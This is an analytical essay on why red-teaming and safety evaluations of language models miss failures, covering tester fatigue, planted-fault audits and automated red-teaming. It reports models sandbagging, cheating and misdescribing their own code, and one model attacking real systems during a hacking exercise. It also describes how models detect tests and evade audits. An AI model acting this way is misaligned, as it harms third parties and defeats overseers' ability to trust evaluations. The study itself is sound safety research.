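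Later work has extended the method within these limits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) split 7,725 queries into two groups and used the risks in the smaller group to predict the worst cases in the larger one. The predictions were reliable, but the queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so the two groups were probably very similar. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. An agent can be predictable and still dangerous, so the training also discourages agents from becoming more predictable by becoming riskier.

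### Why red teams break the estimates

Red-teamers learn as they go. An expert may make 500 attempts without finding a failure, then discover a trick and find ten in the next 50. A curve of failures found would have been flat for the first 500 attempts.

Even fuzzers do this to some extent, because many save promising inputs and build on them. The chance of finding a particular error then rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk here. An engineer who relies on them might need a campaign many times longer to reach the level of safety they indicate. In Böhme's earlier experiment, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the image library's code after ten minutes and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes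 later. It actually reached 83.3%, because it had found a way into new parts of the code.

Red-teamers also copy one another. When someone publishes a jailbreak, many testers try variations of it and find the same failures repeatedly. This lowers the share of failures seen only once and makes the search look more complete than it is. Payment rules can make it look less complete. If a bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, nobody has a reason to report it again, so every flaw appears to have been found only once.

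A curve can also flatten because the searcher has stopped looking properly. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted different numbers of vulnerabilities in code and asked language models to list them all. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when there was one per file, but only 39% when there were nine. Models typically reported three or four of the nine and then stopped. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's list of flaws is complete.

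Anthropic's 2026 bounty shows how wrong an estimate can be. Participants found five serious flaws in one design over 569,000 queries. Even if all five were of different kinds and each turned up only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next query reveals a new kind would be less than 1 in 100,000. That may be about right for another query from the same participants, but not for one from the outside experts who broke the same system.

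### Searching again after a repair

Estimates based on past attempts also become outdated when the developer changes the system. Fixing a failure removes it from the count, but the fix may create new failures or leave similar ones in place. Testers can search again after the fix, and a large drop in successful attacks looks like strong evidence that the fix worked.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such a drop. The system attacks a chatbot and its reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers during training. An attacking model builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For example, it might pose as a forensic expert who needs a realistic fake video for a courtroom demonstration. ARES then uses successful combinations more often.

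In the first round, 63.5% of the attempts exposed a vulnerability. Liang and colleagues used these failures to retrain the reward model and then the chatbot. When they attacked the retrained system, the rate was 4.3%. They conclude that retraining eliminated "the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities".

The drop is evidence that the repair worked against this kind of attack, but we can't use it to estimate how many other vulnerabilities remain. ARES trained the chatbot to resist prompts built from its own list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, then tested it with the same framework. The chatbot will probably do better on those tests than against attacks built in other ways.

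Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbot on three outside sets of harmful requests, which give a better idea of how far the improvement extends. The share of replies that were not completely safe fell from 25% to 5% on one set, from 21% to 3% on another and from 26% to 4% on the third. These are five- to sevenfold reductions, compared with about fifteenfold on ARES's own attacks, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. The repair clearly helped beyond the prompts that ARES generated.

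Some blind spots could affect all of these results. An AI judge decided which replies were harmful, both when ARES searched for failures and when the researchers measured the improvement. Three human experts agreed with it on nearly all of a sample of 100 replies, which is reassuring about ordinary cases but is weak evidence about rare ones. The search covered only single text messages, and Liang and colleagues say it may miss problems in long conversations or with images. They also say they did not design ARES to defend against some well-known jailbreak techniques. The chatbot they tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a much larger model might respond differently.

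At the remaining 4.3% rate, about one attempt in 23 still succeeds. Liang and colleagues describe many of these cases as ambiguous and argue that removing them all would make the chatbot refuse too many harmless requests.

Keeping some tactics out of the repair and using them only in the second round would be more informative, as would having a different team attack the system before and after the repair. If that team's success rate also fell about fifteenfold, the repair would probably have fixed many failures that ARES had not tested for. If the team's rate hardly changed, the fall to 4.3% would mostly show that the chatbot had learned to recognise ARES's attacks.

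## How can we tell a safe system from tired or unskilled testers?

The most direct way is to use positive controls, which means giving the testers some known faults and counting how many they find. Even experts miss a lot. Psychologists have studied why since the Second World War, though mostly with radar signals, X-rays and pictures rather than AI.

### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory tests, people watched for occasional brief signals and detected fewer of them as time went on, with a clear decline after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance helped, but urging people to concentrate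 made no difference.

Researchers still disagree about why people detect less over time. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but become less willing to report anything doubtful. A third possibility is that they stop looking for a while, which is hard to tell apart from a mixture of the other two.

The decline can start even sooner in computer security. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that trained and motivated analysts can start getting worse at spotting threats in under 20 minutes. Attackers can exploit this by flooding a network with harmless signals before the real attack.

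### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an early laboratory experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing any out-of-place cases. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 images in a single session, knowing it was an experiment.

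The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session. The 15 cancers they had missed at work were visible. In the later session, 7 of them were found by all six readers, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one.

The two sessions differed in other ways besides how rare the cancers were. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated at work, where they believed the images came from real patients, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the extra misses.

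When targets are rare, people seem to become more willing to answer that nothing is there, rather than less able to see the targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. The average effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

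Extremely rare targets are the hardest to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Stopping after the first find

Finding one target can make people miss another. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid faint faces in pictures of forests and asked 60 people to find them all. People found a hard-to-see face 58.3% of the time when it was the only one in the picture, but 48.1% when the same picture also contained an easy one. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%, so their advantage over the general public almost disappeared when an easy face was present.

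This was partly because people stopped searching sooner. When they missed a hard face after finding the easy one, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard face that was alone in the picture. People who generally kept looking longer after a first find also found more of the hard faces.

Earlier studies gave mixed results on whether early stopping was to blame. Hollingworth and colleagues put people under time pressure, which may have encouraged them to stop early. Another explanation is that after people find one thing, they look for others that resemble it.

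Both explanations apply only after testers have found a first failure, so they can account for a partly clean result but not a completely clean one. For example, testers may find a few mild failures, write them up and move on, and the developer may then report that the testers found no serious ones.

### From pictures to prompts

Nearly all of these findings come from people looking at images or watching for signals. A red-teamer's work has three parts, and the findings apply to some of them better than others:

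- **Reading the replies.** This is the closest match. A tester who has read 500 harmless replies may skim over the harmful one, much as a radiologist may pass over a cancer. One difference is that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a reply stays on the screen.
- **Deciding when to stop.** Red-teamers also have to decide how long to keep going without success, and they have even less to encourage them. In Anthropic's 2026 bounty, serious flaws turned up less than once in 50,000 queries, which makes them far rarer than the targets in these experiments.
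- **Thinking of an attack.** This has no counterpart in the experiments. A cancer is already in the image, but a harmful reply doesn't exist until someone writes the prompt that produces it. A tester can read every reply with perfect attention and still find nothing.

We therefore shouldn't use the 30% of cancers that radiologists missed to estimate how many failures red-teamers miss. If an automated judge checks the replies, tired people can't overlook a successful attack, though the judge will miss some kinds of attack itself.

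When people judge items one at a time without feedback, and one category becomes rarer, they tend to widen that category. Caruso and colleagues describe this as almost the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Testers whose model rarely misbehaves may start to report replies they would earlier have called harmless. The number of reported failures could then stay steady even as the serious ones disappear.

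### How much testers differ

In Anthropic's public demonstration, only 4 of 339 participants got through all eight levels. If a developer had picked 20 of those participants at random, there would have been a 78% chance of getting none of the four, and with 100 people the chance would still have been 25%. Some of the other 335 might have succeeded if they had kept going, but a small team can clearly miss a weakness because it doesn't include the right person.

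Specialist skill makes a large difference too. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, an experienced red-teamer's combinations of jailbreak techniques worked far more often than random combinations. A beginner would probably do better than chance, so the gap between an expert and a beginner would be smaller.

Instructions determine where people look. The workers in *Beat the Machine* mostly brought back harmless pages until the researchers gave them a separate task for each kind of error. AI testers can be misdirected too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search models for planted behaviours. In some runs, they gave it summaries of conversations produced by another testing tool, which mostly looked for dramatic sabotage. With the summaries, the agent found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a strong concern for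 animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. It also questioned the model about a third as often when it had the summaries.

Pay matters partly because it determines who stays. Suppose a bounty offers $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a tester thinks 12 hours of work would have a 1 in 100 chance of finding one. The expected reward is $150, or $12.50 an hour. Skilled people can usually earn more elsewhere, so they may leave just as failures become rare. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards also reduce the low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare) in visual searches.

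A mixed team can divide the work according to its members' strengths, as one red-teamer described in interviews for *AURA* (2024). The evidence is mixed on whether adding a second person to do the same job helps. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which a second searcher didn't.

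### What the work does to testers

Red-teamers may also suffer effects that last much longer than a loss of concentration. They must imagine what a malicious person might want, get the model to produce it, record how harmful it is, and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares this with content moderation, the job of reviewing disturbing posts, but notes that red-teamers help create the material, often by playing a role. Many aren't employees of the company whose model they test, so they may lack health benefits that would pay for treatment.

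In *AURA*, content workers, including red-teamers, reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger, and moral injury (distress about having taken part in something they feel is wrong). These effects lasted long after the exposure. But direct evidence about red-teamers was still scarce in 2024, so *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, published that year, relied largely on research about moderators, police investigators, journalists and emergency workers.

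This probably affects the results as well as the testers. Testers who sleep badly will probably search less well, and some may avoid the most disturbing subjects. A clean result on child abuse or torture could then be partly due to testers' reluctance to look. Rotating people through such subjects would limit each person's exposure and bring in fresh testers.

### Planting known faults

Many countries already test their airport baggage screeners with planted faults. As Becker and colleagues explain, the X-ray system projects an image of a gun or a bomb into a real passenger's bag. If a screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to take more training.

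A developer could do much the same with AI:

1. Choose the kind of fault the campaign is looking for, such as a willingness to help with cyberattacks.
2. Train several copies of the model to have such a fault, each with a different trigger, and check that the triggers work. Keep some sound copies too.
3. Mix the copies with the real system so that testers can't tell which one they are testing.
4. Let the testers search with their usual time, tools and pay.
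5. Count how many planted faults they find, and how many sound copies they wrongly report.
6. Repeat this late in the campaign with new faults, having decided at random which faults to use early and which to use late.

Suppose a fresh team finds 6 of 10 planted faults. Our best estimate is that it would miss a real fault of the same kind 40% of the time. If the same team finds only 2 of 10 late in the campaign, that estimate rises to 80%.

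Suppose that half of 200 systems have one such fault, and that neither team ever raises a false alarm. The fresh team passes all 100 sound systems and 40 of the faulty ones, so 29% of the 140 systems it passes have a fault. The tired team passes all 100 sound systems and 80 of the faulty ones, so 44% of the 180 systems it passes have a fault. Since 50% of the systems had a fault before testing, a pass from the tired team is very weak evidence that a system is sound.

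Ten faults at each stage are too few for a firm conclusion. If the team found 8 of the 20 faults and its ability had not changed, there would still be about a 1 in 12 chance that at least 6 of those 8 came from the first stage. If there were 20 faults at each stage, and the team found 12 in the first and 4 in the second, the chance of at least 12 of those 16 coming from the first stage would be about 1 in 90.

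Planting faults also changes how testers search. Becker and colleagues had students look for rare letters among similar ones, and mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%. But when students looked for two different letters and the researchers planted only one, they got no better at finding the other. If a developer plants only one kind of fault, the testers' score may therefore overstate how well they find other kinds.

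The main reason to plant faults is to measure the testers. Planting can also improve a search, but so can other methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not help readers detect more cancers than having two people read each image.

### What auditing exercises have found

In an auditing exercise, one team plants faults in some models and another tries to work out which models have them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute, where the planted fault was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Two of the five models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the first team had given some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second team.

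The second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three sound models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

Training on a single worked example of the test restored both sandbaggers' full ability. But it also improved some of the sound models, so the team couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging.

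The false alarms matter as much as the miss. The calculation with 200 systems assumed there were none, but if a team flags safe systems as often as faulty ones, a clean result from that team is no evidence of safety.

An audit by Anthropic went better. The company trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two normal ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent told the sabotaging models from the normal ones. The task was easier because Anthropic had not trained the models to hide the sabotage.

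Neither exercise used enough models to give a reliable detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues got far more data by replacing the human searchers with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent searched each model 16 times with each set of tools. A search counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

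With the most successful tool, another AI wrote many varied openings, and the tested model continued them as ordinary text instead of as a chat. For the last column of this table, we again start from even odds and assume no false alarms.

| Search | Planted behaviour found | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 models, chat only | 35.5% of runs | 39% |
| All 56 models, best tool | 58.0% of runs | 30% |
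| Hidden scepticism about AI regulation, chat only | 1 of 16 runs | 48% |
| The same behaviour in the same model, best tool | 15 of 16 runs | 6% |

The last two rows have the same searcher and model and differ only in the tool. Someone who saw only the chat results might have concluded that the model had no such bias. Having a tool isn't enough, though. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of the runs, and its overall success rate was no better than with chat alone.

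### Are planted faults too easy to find?

A planted fault may be easier to find than a real one, which would make the testers look better than they are. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. Some models also reveal their planted faults readily. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited 163 models with planted biases, such as biases about race or gender. The more readily a model expressed its bias, the more often the agent tended to find it through conversation alone, with a correlation of 0.79.

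A clean result could be much less reassuring if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a fault, and testers find 90% of planted faults. If they are equally good at finding real faults, a clean result reduces the chance of a fault to 9%. If they are only half as likely to find a real fault, the chance is still 35%.

But planted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their first team trained the models to fool the searchers, while a fault that arises by accident might be less well hidden. A real sandbagger might also reveal its sandbagging by writing out its reasoning. But it might also adapt to the testers' methods, which a model with a simple password can't do.

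Developers can make the measurement fairer by planting the same fault by different methods and using the lowest detection rate. In *AuditBench*, the average detection rate across tools was 51% for the planting method that was easiest to detect and 22% for the hardest. Developers can also use natural faults. The mammogram experiment included some cancers that radiologists had missed a year or two before they were diagnosed. The equivalent for AI would be to take an old version of a model with a jailbreak that people discovered only after its release, and give it to testers who don't know about the jailbreak.

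The objection also matters less when the testers do badly. If they miss most of the planted faults, which are supposed to be easy, we have no reason to expect them to find hard ones. And if the planted faults are equally easy early and late in the campaign, a fall in the testers' score still suggests that they have got worse.

### Tired testers, or no failures left?

When testers find fewer new failures, they may be tired, or they may have found nearly everything they can. Planted faults help to tell which. Suppose a team's new finds drop from 20 a week to 2. If the share of planted faults it catches also fell from 60% to 6%, fatigue alone could explain the drop. If that share fell only to 50%, fatigue would explain a drop to about 17 a week, and the rest of the drop is probably because the team has fewer failures left that it can find.

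Developers can also change one part of the search and see whether failures start to turn up again.

| Change | Likely explanation if failures turn up again |
|---|---|
| The same testers come back after a rest | They were tired |
| Fresh readers go through the old replies | The testers had produced failures but overlooked them |
| New testers use the same methods | The old testers were tired or less skilled |
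| The same testers get new methods | They had been looking in the wrong place |
| The reward goes up | They had not been trying hard enough, or better testers had left |

Rereading the old replies probably takes the least work of these checks, and it needs no new attacks. Evans and colleagues did the same kind of check when they showed radiologists cancers that the radiologists or their coworkers had missed.

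If new testers find only failures that earlier testers had already reported, this suggests that few are left to find, at least for people who work in that way. Quickly finding a new failure suggests that more remain. Amazon's researchers found a narrow bypass in Claude Fable 5 after other testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model, though the Amazon team may have been looking for something different.

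Groups of testers often differ in several ways at once. Outside experts later found universal jailbreaks that participants in Anthropic's 2026 bounty had missed. The experts were more skilled, but they also used automated tools and put in a lot of effort, so we can't tell which of these the participants had lacked. Giving some of the original participants the same tools would have helped us find out.

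## What if the system knows it is being tested, or outmatches its testers?

Rested and skilled testers find more failures only if the model fails during the test and they recognise the failure. Newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. They also now solve problems that the people marking their answers get wrong.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer.

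To measure how well models can tell tests from real use, they gave 12 models records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company did best. Even at 0.89, a model ranks about one pair in nine the wrong way round.

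It is hard to measure how often models consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for the model as 43%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

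These figures measure different things. The 96% includes every case where the model raised the question during one test. For the 43%, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge counted a transcript only if the awareness seemed to shape a real choice. On this second measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36%.

A model's written reasoning reveals only some of its awareness that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied probes to the internal activity of six open-weight models. The probes could partly separate test prompts from real ones in every model. Yet on an honesty test, an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies.

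Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning can presumably also recognise that it is being tested without writing it down.

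Knowing that it is being tested lets a model sandbag strategically, which means underperforming on purpose. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) divides sandbagging into two kinds. A model might hide a dangerous ability so that its developer will release it with fewer restrictions, or it might hold back on work that safety depends on, such as reviewing code for security flaws.

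A low score doesn't prove sandbagging, because a poor harness can also hide an ability, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A score below chance is more suspicious. On 100 questions with four choices each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the test taker knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect faked symptoms.

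*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested the idea on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. This can leave a score near chance, which makes deliberate underperformance look like ignorance.

### Does the suspicion change anything?

A model could consider in 96% of cases that it is in a test and still behave exactly as it would in real use, just as a driver who notices a police car may already have been keeping to the speed limit. The percentage alone doesn't show whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how far it changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

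Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to plant malicious code in software that real people maintained.

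In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on weak grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes nothing is real can do as much damage as one that disregards harm.

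The simplest way to find out whether awareness of a test affects a model's behavior is to run two versions of the same task and tell the model in one of them that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs when it wasn't told about the test and 7% when it was. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work covers only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% is hard to explain if knowing about the test didn't affect its behavior.

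The small change for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. The model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have suspected one before the warning. The second possibility limits the method for a model like Mythos 5.2, which had usually raised the possibility of a test without being prompted.

*Value Leakage* (2026) used a similar warning in a study of whether models' own values bias their answers. The warning reduced the bias in almost all the models. This suggests that most of them had not been treating the original prompts as tests, because the warning would have changed little if they had. A version of the study that looked more like a test might therefore have understated the bias.

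Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. They find the pattern that goes with "this is a test", strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. The advantage is that researchers can weaken a suspicion the model already has, but the change can also damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong enough changes left one model returning empty replies, so a model may behave differently for reasons other than a change in belief.

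Comparing behavior in tests with behavior in real use is the most direct check, but it often comes too late. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

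A model may behave better under test without having a sinister plan. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers reached this view about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared it to people who behave better when watched. Even if that explains the motive, the test still overstates how well the model behaves when nobody is watching. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

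### One decision, many answers

Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts in real use but never fails when it believes it is in a test. The benefit of a longer test then depends on how the model forms that belief.

Suppose a system would fail on 1% of prompts but behaves well whenever it detects a test. If it judges each conversation separately and detects half of the tests, it fails on 0.5% of test prompts, and testers can compensate by using twice as many prompts. If it detects 96% of the tests, they need 25 times as many, or about 7,500 instead of 299 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

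The outlook is much worse if the model decides once and applies the decision to the whole campaign. Let a be the chance that it decides it is in a test, and p its failure rate otherwise. The chance that it passes n prompts is

a + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the test gets longer, but the first stays the same. This table shows the chance that the unsafe model passes when a is 50% and p is 1%.

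| Prompts | The model never suspects a test | It judges each conversation separately | It decides once for the whole campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 68% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 50% |

In the last column, a clean result at most halves the odds that the model is unsafe, even if the testers send a million prompts and a safe model would always pass. Kaur makes the general argument using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If the model's safety affects its answers only through one policy adopted for the test, the answers can't reveal more about its safety than the policy does. Once testers have seen enough answers to identify the policy, they learn nothing more about the model's safety from further answers.

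The argument depends on the model having a single policy. Kaur presents this as a possibility, and nobody has shown that a current model works this way. Real models sometimes mistake tests for real use, and may judge differently from task to task. But test prompts tend to resemble one another, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise many others, and the truth may lie between the last two columns. Testers would then gain more from making the test resemble real use, which lowers *a*, than from making it longer.

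### Failures that people don't recognise

Even when a model behaves naturally under test, testers can mistake its failures for good answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers, before and after RLHF, which is training on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

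The judges had little time, and the model had learned to produce what people approved of, though nobody had told it to deceive them. Helping the judges reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

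Peralice, who ran the Fable 5.2 experiment, nearly made this mistake. An automated grader had marked some of the model's runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them were so plausible that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. A reviewer with less time, or without an automated grader, might have passed those runs.

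Testers can also make the opposite mistake and mark a right answer wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of Astra's disputed answers were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

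As with Adversarial NLI, we should expect more of this as models improve. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model gets half the questions wrong, the key is wrong in about 11% of the cases where they disagree. If the model gets 2% of the questions wrong, that share rises to about 76%.

Chandra and colleagues could find the errors because every problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess. If an expert and a model independently get the same number, it is probably right, and if they disagree, someone has to look again. Much safety-relevant work can't be checked this way. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that security reviews and alignment research have no known right answer, so a human reviewer or a weaker model usually has to judge them. If a model reports five easy flaws in a program and withholds a sixth that is hard to find,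 its report will still look competent to the reviewer.

### Machines as testers

If people are too slow, too few or not knowledgeable enough, AI systems might do the testing. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write questions for another, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, far more than people could have read. But the classifier could flag only the kind of failure it was trained to detect.

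Later systems used the target's replies to improve the next prompt, as a human tester does. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also uses test results to choose which risks to test next. It starts with a wide range of risks, then concentrates on those that have produced failures, while sometimes returning to those it has little information about. It also varies the setting, language and format so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure in different words. One model writes the tests and another judges the results. The target may be a chatbot or an agent with simulated tools.

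CART found more failures than a fixed set of prompts did in every model where the two could be compared. Zhang and colleagues warn that CART's failure rates don't show how often a model fails in real use, because CART is designed to concentrate on weak points.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared automated red-teaming with human red-teaming. Each method had the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

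| Method | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' automated search | 47 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 |
| Fixed attack templates | 18 |
| Human experts | 12 |

The automated search also found failures in all six categories the researchers tested, and they classed 12 of its attack patterns as new. To get this variety, they had to add rules that rewarded different kinds of prompt and required the search to cover every category. Without these rules, it tended to repeat a few templates and miss whole categories.

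Giving people and the machine an equal number of queries should, if anything, favour people, because they can think for longer about each one. At equal cost, the machine's lead would probably be larger. But this comparison involved one small model, and the result depends on how good the machine is. For example, FAR.AI's random search did far worse than its human expert against Grok 4.5.

People still had to sort real failures from false alarms. Wei and colleagues report that their automated detector was 89% accurate. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies, and 10 replies in 1,000 were harmful, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 109 harmless ones. A person would have to check all 118, and might still misjudge the hardest ones.

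### Does an AI tester have the same blind spots?

The main objection to AI testers is that they may miss the same things as the systems they test, because most language models are trained on similar text and many on similar human ratings. If the target doesn't classify an answer as dangerous, a judge built from the same model probably won't either, and running that judge a thousand times would add little.

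When an automated search misses a type of failure, retraining based on its results can miss it too, which is why the chatbot that ARES retrained improved more against ARES's own attacks than on outside tests. Red-teaming is also safety work, so a model that would hold back in a security review might do the same when testing another model, particularly a copy of itself.

One reply is to use testers from different model families. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the models that write and judge the tests changed which failures the tests revealed, so a second family is useful. They also found that a model that writes good tests isn't necessarily a reliable judge. When a second model reviewed the verdicts, it usually agreed with the first judge on whether a test had failed, but less on why and on how serious the failure was.

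Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether real coding sessions were tests. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use, although all the sessions were real. The judges showed little sign of favouring their own family, so replacing a Claude judge with a Gemini one would not have removed this bias.

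The physics problems suggest the same. GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, failed only one of the 50, and the four other systems, from four other developers, failed it too, so none of them could have corrected Astra's answer. One unusual problem is slight evidence, but it illustrates a general difficulty. When the system under test is the strongest available, every tester from another family is weaker and may know nothing that the system doesn't.

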